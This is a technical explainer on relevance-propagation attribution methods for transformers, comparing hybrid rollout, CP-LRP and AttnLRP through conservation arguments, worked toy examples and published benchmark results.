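The two vectors that a skip connection adds can both have positive and negative entries. Suppose one entry of a token's vector is 5, the attention layer adds −4 to it, and the resulting entry of 1 has a relevance of 1. The proportional rule then assigns a relevance of 5 to the old entry and −4 to the update. These add up to 1 as required, but their absolute values add up to 9.

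The growth compounds with each layer. If both scores are split 5 to −4 again in the layer below, they become 25, −20, −20 and 16, which still sum to 1 but have absolute values that add up to 81. After twelve such layers, the absolute values would add up to about 282 billion. Single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven digits, so rounding errors could swamp the original total of 1 long before the twelfth layer, although scores in commonly used networks don't cancel this badly at every entry.

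Chefer and colleagues illustrate the problem with the numbers eᵃ and 1 − eᵃ, which sum to 1 for every a but can be arbitrarily large in magnitude. The conservation equation therefore holds even when the scores are very large. Contributions of the same sign, such as 3 and 1, avoid this problem because neither receives a share larger than the whole. In older convolutional networks, activations are usually non-negative and the positive-only rule is enough to keep the scores small, but transformers have activations of both signs and two skip connections in every block.

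### First uses in translation models

The earliest work on transformers avoided part of the difficulty by not propagating relevance all the way back to the input. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues wanted to know which of the 48 attention heads in a translation model's encoder matter most. They propagated the logit of the predicted word back to the encoder layer of interest, added up the relevance of each head's output neurons, and averaged the result over the words of many translations.

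In each layer, LRP assigned much more relevance to a few heads than to the rest. Its ranking mostly agreed with a simpler measure, the average size of a head's largest attention weight. The clear exception was a head in the first layer that LRP ranked highest in that layer, although its largest weights were low on average. This head turned out to attend to rare words. In models trained on film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained a fairly uncommon one.

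Voita and colleagues also used a separate method, in which the model learned during further training which heads to switch off. With 10 of the 48 encoder heads left, an English–Russian model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. Heads with a recognisable role, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject, were switched off last. LRP had ranked many of these heads highly, so the two methods support each other, at least for whole heads averaged over a dataset. The comparison doesn't test LRP's scores for single tokens in a single prediction.

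Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, propagated relevance all the way to the tokens. A translation model predicts each word from the source sentence and the part of the translation it has already written, and they wanted to measure how much it relies on each. Conservation helps here because all the token scores add up to one total, so if the source tokens hold 0.7 of the relevance, the words already written must hold 0.3.

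They used the positive-only rule for linear layers. For softmax, layer normalisation and skip connections, they first calculated contributions with a Taylor expansion, using the zero vector as reference, and divided the constant term equally among the inputs. The source's share fell as the translation got longer. It dropped sharply when they replaced the words already written with the start of an unrelated sentence, even when this was only one token long. This fits earlier reports of translation models that ignore the source and produce fluent text with the wrong meaning. Models trained on more data relied more on the source.

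These percentages depend on the chosen rule. Voita and colleagues also tried giving negative contributions equal weight, but rejected this because the heatmaps did not seem reasonable to them. Their percentages therefore describe only positive evidence. Arras and colleagues raise another problem, which also applies to hybrid rollout. In both methods, the rules inside the attention layer do not conserve relevance by themselves, and a later normalisation forces the sum to be correct.

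### Hybrid rollout

Chefer and colleagues designed hybrid rollout to produce heatmaps that differ between classes. The method propagates relevance and gradients backward through the network separately, multiplies the two at each attention map, and combines the resulting maps by rollout.

Relevance starts at 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all others, so every score is a fraction of the logit. Linear layers use a version of the positive-only rule. For networks with non-negative activations, this rule usually keeps only positive activations and positive weights. Transformers often use the GELU activation function, which can output negative numbers, so hybrid rollout keeps every activation-weight pair whose product is non-negative, including pairs where both are negative.

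Additions and matrix products need special treatment because both of their operands are computed from the input. A skip connection adds an update to the old vector, and AV multiplies the attention weights by the value vectors. Hybrid rollout sends relevance through both operands. The two resulting sets of scores sum to the relevance that arrived for an addition, and to twice that for a product.

The toy model shows why. Its cat logit is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8. If the logit receives a relevance of 1, the proportional rule gives the cat patch 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 and the dog patch −0.4/0.8 = −0.5. These scores can be assigned either to the attention weights, 0.6 and 0.4, by treating the values as fixed coefficients, or to the values, 2 and −1, by treating the weights as fixed. Assigning them to both gives a total relevance of 2.

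To restore the sum, Chefer and colleagues rescale the scores of each operand. Let S be the relevance that arrived, and let S₁ and S₂ be the total scores of the two operands. After rescaling, the first operand's scores sum to

S · |S₁| / (|S₁| + |S₂|)

and the second operand's to S · |S₂| / (|S₁| + |S₂|). The proportions within each operand stay the same. In a matrix product, S₁ and S₂ both equal S, so the rule just halves everything. The attention weights in the toy model end up with 0.75 and −0.25, and so do the values.

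At a skip connection, the rule can assign positive relevance to an update that pulled the entry down. With scores of 5 for the old entry and −4 for the update, it returns 5/9 and 4/9. Bach and colleagues gave this division by absolute size as an example of conservation without a sensible meaning.

The guarantee also covers only each operand's total relevance. Suppose the old vector is (5, −4), the update is (−4, 5) and each entry of the result has a relevance of 1. The scores are then 5 and −4 for the old vector and −4 and 5 for the update. Each operand's scores sum to 1, half of the total of 2, so the rescaling changes nothing and the large scores pass to the next layer. Achtibat and colleagues report that most earlier ways of forcing conservation, including hybrid rollout, can cause severe numerical instability.

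Once the relevance has reached every attention map, hybrid rollout computes for each block

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

where R holds the relevance of the attention weights. The method then multiplies the blocks together as in plain rollout:

C = Ā(L) ⋯ Ā(2) Ā(1)

The [CLS] row of C again gives the heatmap. For a ViT, the method arranges the scores in the patch grid and interpolates them to the image size. It does not use the relevance that LRP would have assigned to the pixels.

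Chefer and colleagues did not use LRP by itself because, when they propagated relevance to the image under the standard rules, the maps were almost the same for every class. In their perturbation tests, the results for the predicted class and the true class differed by no more than 0.01 points, and they did not differ at all when relevance was read at the last attention map. One likely explanation is that the choice of class changes only where relevance starts, while the lower layers keep directing it to the strongest activations. The gradient reintroduces class information at each block. For example, in one film review, BERT's tokeniser had split "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and hybrid rollout assigned the two pieces to opposite verdicts.

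### What the ablation supports

Chefer and colleagues tested reduced versions of the method on ViT-Base to find out which parts matter. Their main measure of overlap with object outlines is mean intersection over union (mIoU). This is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over object and background.

| Version | mIoU (higher is better) | Positive test (lower is better) | Negative test (higher is better) |
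|---|---|---|---|
| Full hybrid rollout | 61.95 | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Attention weights in place of gradients | 59.88 | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| Only the block nearest the output | 59.93 | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Only a block near the input | 39.06 | 27.33 | 37.42 |

Removing either the gradients or the rollout lowers mIoU by about two points and also worsens the perturbation results. Since the top block alone did well, Chefer and colleagues attribute most of the method's advantage to the combination of relevance and gradients. But the ablation has no version that keeps the gradients and replaces R with plain attention weights, as GAE does, so it cannot show whether relevance is needed.

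Song, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, kept the relevance and tried to improve it using the head roles from the translation work. They let relevance pass only through heads that usually attend to a fixed relative position or follow one of four grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its subject. The remaining steps are the same as in hybrid rollout. They report an improvement of more than 3.56% over earlier methods on text classification, in tests that mask the highest-scoring tokens, and a 33% gain in precision on question answering. However, the method assumes in advance which heads are important. If a model reaches its answer through a head with no recognisable role, the map cannot show it.

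### The squared-relevance objection

Achtibat and colleagues object to the product ∇A ⊙ R itself. They argue that it approximates a mean squared relevance, which is no longer relevance in the sense of LRP, where the scores are parts of the output. The argument follows from the link between LRP and gradients. If relevance is roughly activation times gradient, then R ≈ A ⊙ ∇A, and

∇A ⊙ R ≈ A ⊙ (∇A)²

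Attention weights and squares are never negative, so the result has lost its sign. The clamp that follows finds nothing to remove.

In the toy model, the attention weights' relevances for "cat" are 0.75 for the cat patch and −0.25 for the dog patch, and their gradients are 2 and −1. The products are therefore 1.5 and 0.25. The dog patch gets a positive score because its relevance and gradient are both negative, even though the patch lowers the cat logit. GAE multiplies the gradient by the attention weight A instead of the relevance R, so its product for the dog patch is −0.4, which it correctly sets to zero.

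The cat patch still scores higher for "cat" here, and for "dog" the order reverses, with 0.5 for the cat patch and 3 for the dog patch. The map is still class-specific only because each animal happens to have the larger effect on its own logit. If the first coordinate of the dog patch's value were −2.5 instead of −1, the dog patch would lower the cat logit by a full point. Hybrid rollout would then give the dog patch 6.25 and the cat patch 6, so the strongest evidence against "cat" would be the brightest spot on the map for "cat".

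"Squared relevance" is also slightly inaccurate. The square of A ⊙ ∇A contains A twice, but the product above contains it only once, so the score is the squared relevance divided by the attention weight. For example, a token with a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 2 contributes 1 to the logit, as does a token with a weight of 0.1 and a gradient of 10, but their scores are 2 and 10. When two tokens contribute equally, the method gives a higher score to the one with the smaller attention weight.

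How strongly this affects a trained model depends on how close R is to A ⊙ ∇A. The positive-only rule and the rescaling both move R away from that product. Where R and the gradient end up with opposite signs, multiplying them gives a negative value and the clamp does act. But an explanation is hard to interpret if it avoids the objection only where R and the gradient imply opposite directions for an effect.

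The final map does not sum to the logit either. In the toy model, the two patches score 1.75 in total for "cat", while the logit is 0.8 and LRP distributed a total relevance of 1. Conservation holds during the backward pass, but multiplying by gradients, clamping, adding identity matrices and multiplying blocks each break it. The scores also depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling all the logits leaves the predicted class and the relevances unchanged, but it doubles every gradient. A path through one attention layer then counts twice as much and a path through two layers four times as much, so the ranking of the patches can change.

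## Why is relevance lost in attention heads and layer normalisation, and how can it be kept?

In a transformer, Gradient × Input scores can sum to a value far from the logit, even though the method has none of the extra steps that break conservation in hybrid rollout. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traced the problem to attention heads and layer normalisation, and proposed a new rule for each. Later papers call the resulting method conservative propagation, or CP-LRP.

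### Checking conservation one layer at a time

Seen as a form of LRP, Gradient × Input gives every number inside the network a relevance equal to its value times its gradient. For a layer with inputs x and outputs z, Ali and colleagues write the rule as

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ/zⱼ) · R(zⱼ)

One can therefore check each layer separately, by comparing the sum of the R(xᵢ) with the sum of the R(zⱼ).

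The sum of xᵢ · ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ over the inputs is the rate at which zⱼ grows when all the inputs grow by the same percentage. A layer therefore conserves relevance if raising every input by 1% also raises every output by 1%, as happens in skip connections and in linear layers without biases. If the outputs don't change, the inputs' relevances add up to zero, and if the outputs rise by 2%, the total relevance doubles.

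*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves both failures in general form. Dividing one conserving function by another makes the total relevance zero, and multiplying two of them doubles it. In a transformer, layer normalisation divides a token's vector by its standard deviation, and an attention head multiplies token vectors by weights that also depend on the tokens.

### Layer normalisation

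For a token vector x, the core of layer normalisation is

z = (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and is unrelated to the ε-rule. Ali and colleagues leave out the learned scale and shift that follow.

Subtracting the mean conserves relevance, because the centred values grow in proportion to the input. The division doesn't. If we multiply the centred vector by a factor s, the numerator grows with s, but so does the standard deviation underneath it. At s = 1, the numerator changes an entry z at the rate z, and the denominator changes it at the rate −z · Var/(Var + ε). Adding the two gives

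Σ R(x) = (1 − Var/(Var + ε)) · Σ R(z)

With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, about one millionth of the relevance remains after layer normalisation. This is because rescaling an individual input doesn't change the model's prediction, as *Layer Normalization* (2016) points out, and Gradient × Input, summed over a layer's inputs, measures the response to that rescaling.

The individual scores need not be small, though. For example, the token vector (1, 1, −1, −1) has mean 0 and variance 1, so normalisation leaves it practically unchanged. If the logit is three times the first normalised entry plus the second, it equals 3 + 1 = 4.

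| Entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance after normalisation | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Before it, with Gradient × Input | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Before it, with the standard deviation held constant | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

In the second row, the total has collapsed, but two entries still have scores of 1 and −1. The second entry added 1 to the logit but now appears as evidence against it. A heatmap normally sums the scores of a token's entries to get one score per token, so the cancellation affects the score that the reader sees.

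How much relevance cancels in layer normalisation depends on where the model normalises. In a ViT, the skip connections carry part of each token's relevance around the normalisation, so only the part that went through an attention or feed-forward layer cancels. This can still ruin a heatmap. In a one-layer ViT, the cat patch can reach [CLS] only through attention, so the scores of its entries would add up to almost zero however much the patch mattered.

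The original transformer normalises after every addition, so relevance cannot bypass the normalisation. Each normalisation resets every token's total relevance to nearly zero. Any total left at the input must therefore come from what the layers below the lowest normalisation added or absorbed.

### Attention heads

An attention head computes

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ

where the aᵢⱼ are the attention weights. (Ali and colleagues treat the value map as a separate linear layer, so the head here averages the token vectors themselves.) The tokens enter this formula twice. They supply the vectors that the head averages, and they also determine the weights, through the matching scores sᵢⱼ that go into the softmax. Gradient × Input follows both routes, and the total becomes

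Σ R(x) = Σ R(o) + 2 Σᵢ Covᵢ(s, x) · ∂yₜ/∂oᵢ

The left side counts every token in both of its roles, attending and being attended to. Covᵢ is the covariance between the matching scores and the token vectors, with each token j weighted by aᵢⱼ. It appears twice because a matching score is the product of a query and a key, which contribute equally.

The extra term is zero if the matching scores are uncorrelated with the parts of the token vectors that the logit depends on. Ali and colleagues think this is unlikely because the scores are computed from those same vectors.

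They state the equation under the assumption that the matching scores and the token vectors both average to zero under the attention weights. Taken literally, this can't be right, because the weighted average of the token vectors is the head's output, which would then always be zero. But the assumption isn't needed, because the two extra terms in their derivation are already covariances before they apply it.

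Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose vectors are single numbers, 5 and −1, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Its output, which we take to be the logit, is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−1) = 2.6. These weights require the first token's matching score to be about 0.405 higher than the second's. The covariance between the scores and the tokens' numbers is then 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.405 × 6, or about 0.58, where 6 is the difference between 5 and −1.

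If the matching scores are proportional to the numbers being read, Gradient × Input assigns 3.49 and −0.30 to the two tokens and 0.58 to the token doing the reading. The total is 3.77, which is 45% more than the head's output. With the two weights swapped, the total would be only 0.23 for an output of 1.4. The total can therefore be too high or too low, and Ali and colleagues warn that the explanation may over-represent some heads and under-represent others.

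### The remedy

CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. The head is then an ordinary linear layer whose weights happen to be aᵢⱼ, and the proportional rule applies:

R(xⱼ) = Σᵢ (aᵢⱼxⱼ / Σₖ aᵢₖxₖ) · R(oᵢ)

In the example, the first token gets 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 and the second gets 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4, which add up to the output of 2.6. In the earlier cat and dog model, the same rule assigns the two patches 1.2 and −0.4, their exact contributions to the cat logit.

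For layer normalisation, CP-LRP holds the factor 1/√(Var + ε) constant. What remains is the subtraction of the mean, which is linear. Ali and colleagues write it as multiplication by a centring matrix,

C = I − (1/N) · 𝟏

where 𝟏 is a matrix filled with ones. The last row of the table above shows the effect. The total of 4 survives, and the third and fourth entries now get a share because their low values pull the mean down, which raises the first two entries relative to it.

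The paper calls N the number of tokens in the input sequence, which can mislead a reader who implements the rule from the formula. Standard layer normalisation averages over the features of one token. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which places several attribution methods in a common framework, describes layer normalisation in this standard way, as coupling a token's features through their mean and variance. Averaging over tokens would move relevance from one word to another, whereas averaging over features keeps it within the word.

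### Two detach() calls

Nobody has to program these rules explicitly. In PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, calling detach() on a quantity leaves its value alone but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. Ali and colleagues put one such call in every attention head and one in every layer normalisation:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ.detach() · xⱼ

z = (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε).detach()

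They then run Gradient × Input as usual. The model's prediction stays the same, since the calls affect only the backward pass.

Arras and colleagues prove that this shortcut gives the same scores as the explicit LRP rules. For linear layers, it reproduces the ε-rule with ε set to zero. Its small advantage over the explicit version is that it needs no stabiliser, because the gradient never divides by a neuron's total.

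They also note that early implementations, including that of Ali and colleagues, left out the activation function in the feed-forward layers. Plain Gradient × Input also fails there if the function is curved. For example, GELU turns an input of 1 into 0.84, but its slope there is 1.08, so the input's relevance comes out 29% larger than the output's. The fix is to write the output as the input times the ratio of output to input, and to hold that ratio constant with a third detach(). Mehri and colleagues do the same, and also hold the attention weights and the denominator in the normalisation constant.

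Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found in *HiLRP* that if a single normalisation layer lacks its rule, every token's total relevance becomes exactly zero and the software raises no error. A layer can lack the rule because timm, a library of image models, has variants of the normalisation layer that bypass a change made to the standard one. Their code therefore checks every normalisation layer and stops if it finds one without the rule.

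Nishankar and colleagues extended an LRP method to five image models without adding rules for the models' new layer types. On four of them, the relevance at the input summed to 0.00, which they attribute to the normalisation layers. The highest-scoring pixel still fell on the object in 80% to 93% of the images. Scores that sum to zero can still have a clear maximum, as in the four-entry example, so looking at the maps would not have revealed the fault.

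### Does the total match the logit?

Ali and colleagues checked conservation on two trained models by plotting each model's output for each example against the sum of the input scores. One model was a BERT-based classifier for SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The other was a Graphormer, a transformer for graphs, which read handwritten digits from MNIST as networks of small image regions.

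The relevance scores summed to a value much closer to the model's output with CP-LRP than with Gradient × Input. On MNIST, the Gradient × Input totals were almost anticorrelated with the output, so those scores can't be read as shares of it.

CP-LRP still missed the diagonal slightly, which Ali and colleagues attribute mainly to the biases in linear layers. The lack of a rule for activation functions may also have contributed, at least in models where those functions are curved. In a later ablation on image models, Nishankar and colleagues found that CP-LRP kept 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 for a rule that also sends relevance through the softmax. Using the two conservative rules therefore doesn't guarantee that a real network conserves relevance overall.

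### Which of the two rules matters more?

To see what each rule contributes, Ali and colleagues applied them separately and together. Their activation test is a form of insertion that starts from a sentence of unknown-word tokens and reports the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. Their pruning test removes the tokens with the smallest absolute scores first and measures how far the logits move from their original values. On SST-2 they found:

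| Version | Activation (higher is better) | Pruning (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.847 | 2.10 |
| With the attention rule | 0.855 | 2.02 |
| With the normalisation rule | 0.907 | 1.78 |
| With both rules | 0.908 | 1.56 |

In the activation test, the normalisation rule accounts for nearly all of the gain. This fits the analysis, in which normalisation removes almost all of the total relevance while attention only distorts it. The normalisation rule alone beat the attention rule alone in this test on all nine datasets in the study, which also included tweets, dialogue and molecules. On IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, the attention rule alone did slightly worse than plain Gradient × Input (0.911 against 0.920).

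The attention rule is worth keeping. In the pruning test on SST-2, adding it to the normalisation rule lowered the error from 1.78 to 1.56, a much larger improvement than it made alone. Perhaps the attention rule has little effect until the normalisation rule has restored the totals it works with, although the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

On MNIST, CP-LRP raised the activation score surprisingly little, from 0.942 to 0.948, compared with 0.324 for random. A larger gain seemed likely because the Gradient × Input totals for this model ran almost opposite to the output. Evidently, a method can rank image regions well even when it gets their total badly wrong.

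Other comparisons also give mixed results. Arras and colleagues used over 28,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a noun of the opposite number separates the subject from its verb. They scored each token's relevance to a language model's preference for the singular or plural verb, then checked whether the subject ranked in the top two.

| Model | Random scores | Gradient × Input | CP-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
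| BERT (base) | 0.080 | 0.292 | 0.688 |
| GPT-2 (small) | 0.277 | 0.262 | 0.738 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.241 | 0.365 | 0.690 |

On GPT-2, Gradient × Input did no better than chance at finding the subject, while CP-LRP found it about three times in four. This strongly supports the two rules on text, assuming that a model that picks the right verb form must be relying on the subject.

CP-LRP's advantage disappears on images. Mehri and colleagues deleted parts of ImageNet pictures, starting with those ranked most relevant, and measured the damage to a ViT's accuracy, with higher scores for better maps. CP-LRP scored 33.3 and Gradient × Input 34.4, against 26.5 for a random order. Their corrected version of Gradient × Input, which adds the activation rule, scored 38.6. The missing activation rule may therefore explain part of CP-LRP's poor result, unless the two implementations differ in some other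 way. But even the corrected version scored only 21.6 on a set of medical X-rays, compared with 25.5 for plain Gradient × Input.

### What the constants leave out

CP-LRP conserves relevance by ignoring some of the ways a token can affect the output. It treats the attention weights as constants, so no relevance flows to the queries and keys that produced them. In the example where the head attended to 5 and −1, the query token had a relevance of 0.58 under Gradient × Input, but has zero under CP-LRP.

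Suppose a model answers the question "What colour is the car?" about a picture. The word "car" may matter mainly because it directs the model's attention to the part of the image that shows the car. CP-LRP assigns relevance to that region for the colour, but none to "car" for directing attention there. The word can still receive relevance through its value vector if other tokens read information from it.

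*Playing the Network Backward* describes CP-LRP as explaining the network given the attention pattern it computed for the input. The heatmap shows which tokens supplied the content of the answer under that pattern, but not why the model attended where it did. Achtibat and colleagues object to this omission, and AttnLRP also propagates relevance through the attention weights.

In the cat and dog model, CP-LRP assigns the cat patch a relevance of 1.2 for "cat", but removing the patch from the sequence lowers the logit by 1.8. The other 0.6 comes from the cat patch competing with the dog patch in the softmax, which a map with fixed attention weights can't represent.

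Treating the standard deviation in layer normalisation as a constant hides a similar effect. If one entry of a token's vector is very large, it raises the standard deviation, which shrinks all the other entries. An entry can weaken the evidence for a class in this way without receiving any negative relevance.

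## How does AttnLRP carry relevance through softmax and matrix products?

CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants, which Achtibat and colleagues argue makes its maps less faithful and leaves part of every attention layer unexplained. Their method, AttnLRP, also sends relevance through the weights, so it needs one rule for multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input and another for the softmax.

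A Wikipedia passage about Mount Everest illustrates the difference between CP-LRP and AttnLRP. Asked how high an expedition had climbed in 1922, LLaMA 2-7B had written "8," and correctly continued with "3". CP-LRP assigned much of the relevance for this "3" to the start-of-text marker and some to irrelevant words such as "attracts". AttnLRP gave the correct token in the passage the highest score. This is only one example, but it shows the kind of error AttnLRP is meant to remove.

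### Linear layers and activation functions

AttnLRP applies LRP's general Taylor step to each operation in turn, so an input's share of the relevance is its value times the derivative, divided by the output. For each operation, one has to choose the reference point and decide what happens to the bias, the part of the output that these first-order terms fail to account for. Linear layers follow the ε-rule, and their learned biases keep their share of the relevance. (For image models, Achtibat and colleagues replace the ε-rule in many layers with the γ-rule, which reduces noise.)

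An activation function has one input and one output, so AttnLRP's identity rule assigns the bias to that input and passes all the relevance through unchanged. In the earlier GELU example, the first-order term is 1.08 and the output is 0.84, so the rule assigns the input a bias of −0.24.

### Equal halves for a product

Multiplication is harder because every factor can claim the whole result. For a product f of N factors, each first-order term xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ equals f, so the terms add up to N times f and the bias is −(N − 1)f. If the factors share the bias equally, each one receives

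Rᵢ = R/N

where R is the relevance of the product. For 0.6 × 5 = 3, both first-order terms are 3 and the bias is −3, which leaves 1.5 for each factor.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, gives the same answer. The calculation starts with all factors at a baseline of zero, switches them to their actual values one by one, and credits each with the change it causes. A factor's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. A product stays at zero until the last factor is switched, so that factor gets all the credit. Each factor comes last equally often, so their average credits are equal.

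However, the result depends on the baseline. A head with no preference between two tokens gives each a weight of 0.5, so zero is not an obvious neutral value for an attention weight. With a baseline of 0.5 for the weight and zero for the value, the Shapley value assigns 0.25 of the 3 to the weight and 2.75 to the value. This split is much closer to CP-LRP's, which assigns the whole 3 to the value.

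Arras and colleagues trace both choices to earlier work on recurrent networks. CP-LRP's choice corresponds to the signal-take-all rule, which gives all the relevance to a signal and none to the gate that controls how much of the signal passes. The equal split resembles a rule for a modified type of recurrent network.

In the matrix product O = AV, each entry of O is a sum of products. AttnLRP divides the relevance among the terms of the sum with the ε-rule and then splits each term's relevance in half:

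R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ · R(Oⱼₚ) / (2Oⱼₚ + ε)

R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ · R(Oⱼₚ) / (2Oⱼₚ + ε)

Here j is the token that attends, i is the token it attends to, and p indexes the entries of the value vector. The 2 in the denominator produces the same halves as the rescaling in hybrid rollout, but Achtibat and colleagues object that that rescaling doesn't follow from a Taylor expansion.

*Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the principle to linear layers by treating the weight matrix as a factor, so the model's parameters also receive relevance.

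### The softmax rule

Let x be the matching scores that enter the softmax, s the attention weights that come out, and R′ the relevance of those weights. Raising xᵢ raises its own weight at the rate sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) and lowers every other weight sⱼ at the rate sᵢsⱼ. Putting these derivatives into the Taylor step, with the actual input as the reference point, gives

Rᵢ = xᵢ (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

The earlier example of a head that reads 5 and −1 shows the whole sequence. Softmax turns the matching scores of 0.405 and 0 into weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so the head's output is 2.6. We give that output a relevance of 2.6.

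| | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Value | 5 | −1 | |
| Contribution to the output | 3.0 | −0.4 | 2.6 |
| Relevance of the value | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| Relevance of the attention weight | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| Relevance of the matching score | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |

The first matching score receives a relevance of 0.405 × (1.5 − 0.6 × 1.3) ≈ 0.29. The second receives none because it is zero. The attention weights had a total relevance of 1.3, so the remaining 1.01 is assigned to the bias and is not propagated further.

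Achtibat and colleagues justify this bias by pointing out that a softmax gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N even when all the matching scores are zero. In the example, equal weights would produce an output of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2, and the head's larger weight on the first token raises this to 2.6. The 1.01 in the bias is about half of the 2, and the 0.29 is about half of the extra 0.6. The matching scores therefore receive relevance for the increase that comes from unequal weights, halved because the other half has already gone to the values.

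The matching scores are products of queries and keys, so the product rule applies again and splits the 0.29 into about 0.15 for the query and 0.15 for the first token's key. In this head, Gradient × Input assigned 0.58 to the token that supplies the query. AttnLRP assigns that token a quarter as much because it halves the relevance at both matrix products.

The softmax rule itself adds nothing to the ordinary gradient. Arras and colleagues prove that it is the same as Gradient × Input for that layer. They also show that one can get the equal split by replacing a product ab with

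0.5 · ab + (0.5 · ab).detach()

This has the same value as ab but half the gradient. AttnLRP is therefore Gradient × Input with changes to the products, activation functions and normalisation layers, but not to the softmax.

### Layer normalisation from an expansion at zero

For normalisation, AttnLRP arrives at the same rule as CP-LRP by a different route. The nonlinear part of the layer divides each entry by a quantity that depends on the whole vector:

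fᵢ(x) = xᵢ / g(x)

In LayerNorm, g is the standard deviation. In RMSNorm, a simpler version that Llama models use, it is the root mean square of the entries. Both include a small constant ε under the square root.

Ali and colleagues had found that a Taylor expansion at the actual input assigns almost all the relevance to the bias. Achtibat and colleagues instead expand around the zero vector, where each output depends, to first order, on only one input. As with activation functions, that input also receives the bias's share of the relevance, so the relevance passes through unchanged. The layer's linear steps follow the ε-rule.

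The expansion is a very poor approximation, though. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the slope at zero is 1/√ε = 1,000. For an entry of 1 in a vector with mean 0 and variance 1, the first-order term is 1,000, so the bias has to be −999 to give the actual output of 1. The derivation fits the rule into the same framework as the others, but it gives little reason to think that the rule describes the layer well. The better arguments for the rule are that it conserves relevance and that maps made with it do well in tests.

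### Where relevance is lost

Products, activation functions and normalisation pass on all the relevance they receive, apart from the negligible amount that ε absorbs. Linear layers lose the share assigned to their learned biases, and the softmax can lose much more. In the example, the values keep 1.3 and the matching scores 0.29, a total of 1.59 out of the original 2.6. The softmax's bias term absorbs the other 39%, whereas CP-LRP would have kept all 2.6.

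So AttnLRP conserves less relevance than CP-LRP in this head, even though it covers more of the computation. This may be why, in Nishankar and colleagues' ablation, sending relevance through the softmax kept much less of the total than CP-LRP did.

The halving also affects paths through the network unequally. A path through the values of two attention layers keeps a quarter of the relevance it would have under CP-LRP, while a path along the skip connections loses none. This can change the ranking of the tokens.

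Achtibat and colleagues consider three ways to force the softmax to conserve relevance, and the example shows what goes wrong with each.

- The method can divide the bias's relevance equally among the matching scores, as Voita and colleagues did. The scores then receive about 0.80 and 0.50.
- It can apply the identity rule and pass 1.5 and −0.2 straight through, as hybrid rollout does.
- It can leave out the bias and divide by the sum of the first-order terms alone.

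The first two give relevance to the second matching score, which is zero. Suppose this zero is the sum of two query-key products, 1 and −1. The product rule in the layer below must then divide by 2 × 0 + ε. If ε = 10⁻⁶ and the score's relevance is −0.2, as under the identity rule, the query and the key each receive −200,000 through one product and +200,000 through the other. In the Everest example, both alternatives produced relevances with magnitudes up to about 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, all values stayed between −4 and 4.

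AttnLRP avoids the explosion because its softmax rule multiplies by xᵢ, so a matching score of zero never receives relevance. Similarly, normalisation layers can safely use the identity rule because an input of zero gives an output of zero, which has no relevance to pass on.

Leaving out the bias can reverse signs. The second attention weight has a relevance of −0.2 because it multiplies the −1. The first matching score lowers this weight, which raises the output, so AttnLRP assigns the score a relevance of about +0.05 for this effect. The first-order terms for the second weight add up to −0.10, while the weight itself is 0.4. Without the bias, the rule divides by −0.10 instead of 0.4, which changes the score's relevance from +0.05 to −0.2.

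### Problems with linearising the softmax

AttnLRP's rule uses the slope of the softmax at the actual input, which is almost zero when one token takes nearly all the attention. If the two matching scores were 10 and 0, the first weight would be almost exactly 1 and the head's output almost 5. Half of that output's relevance, 2.5, would go to the attention weights, but the first matching score would receive only about 0.001, even though setting that score to zero would lower the output from about 5 to 2.

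This weakens the case for AttnLRP where it seemed strongest. If the head puts nearly all its attention on the car in the earlier question about the car's colour, AttnLRP gives the word "car" almost no more relevance for directing attention there than CP-LRP does. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge the vanishing slope, but point out that relevance still reaches the input through the values.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) raises a related objection. When matching scores are large but similar, attention looks flat, but removing one token could change it drastically, and the local slope can't capture such a large change. The paper also reports that CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP does on BERT.

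Their other objection is that LRP spreads relevance evenly across the inputs when scores are close to zero, although each input should get almost none. The objection doesn't seem to apply to the matching scores under AttnLRP, because the rule multiplies by xᵢ and the bias absorbs the rest. It would apply to the variant that divides the bias equally.

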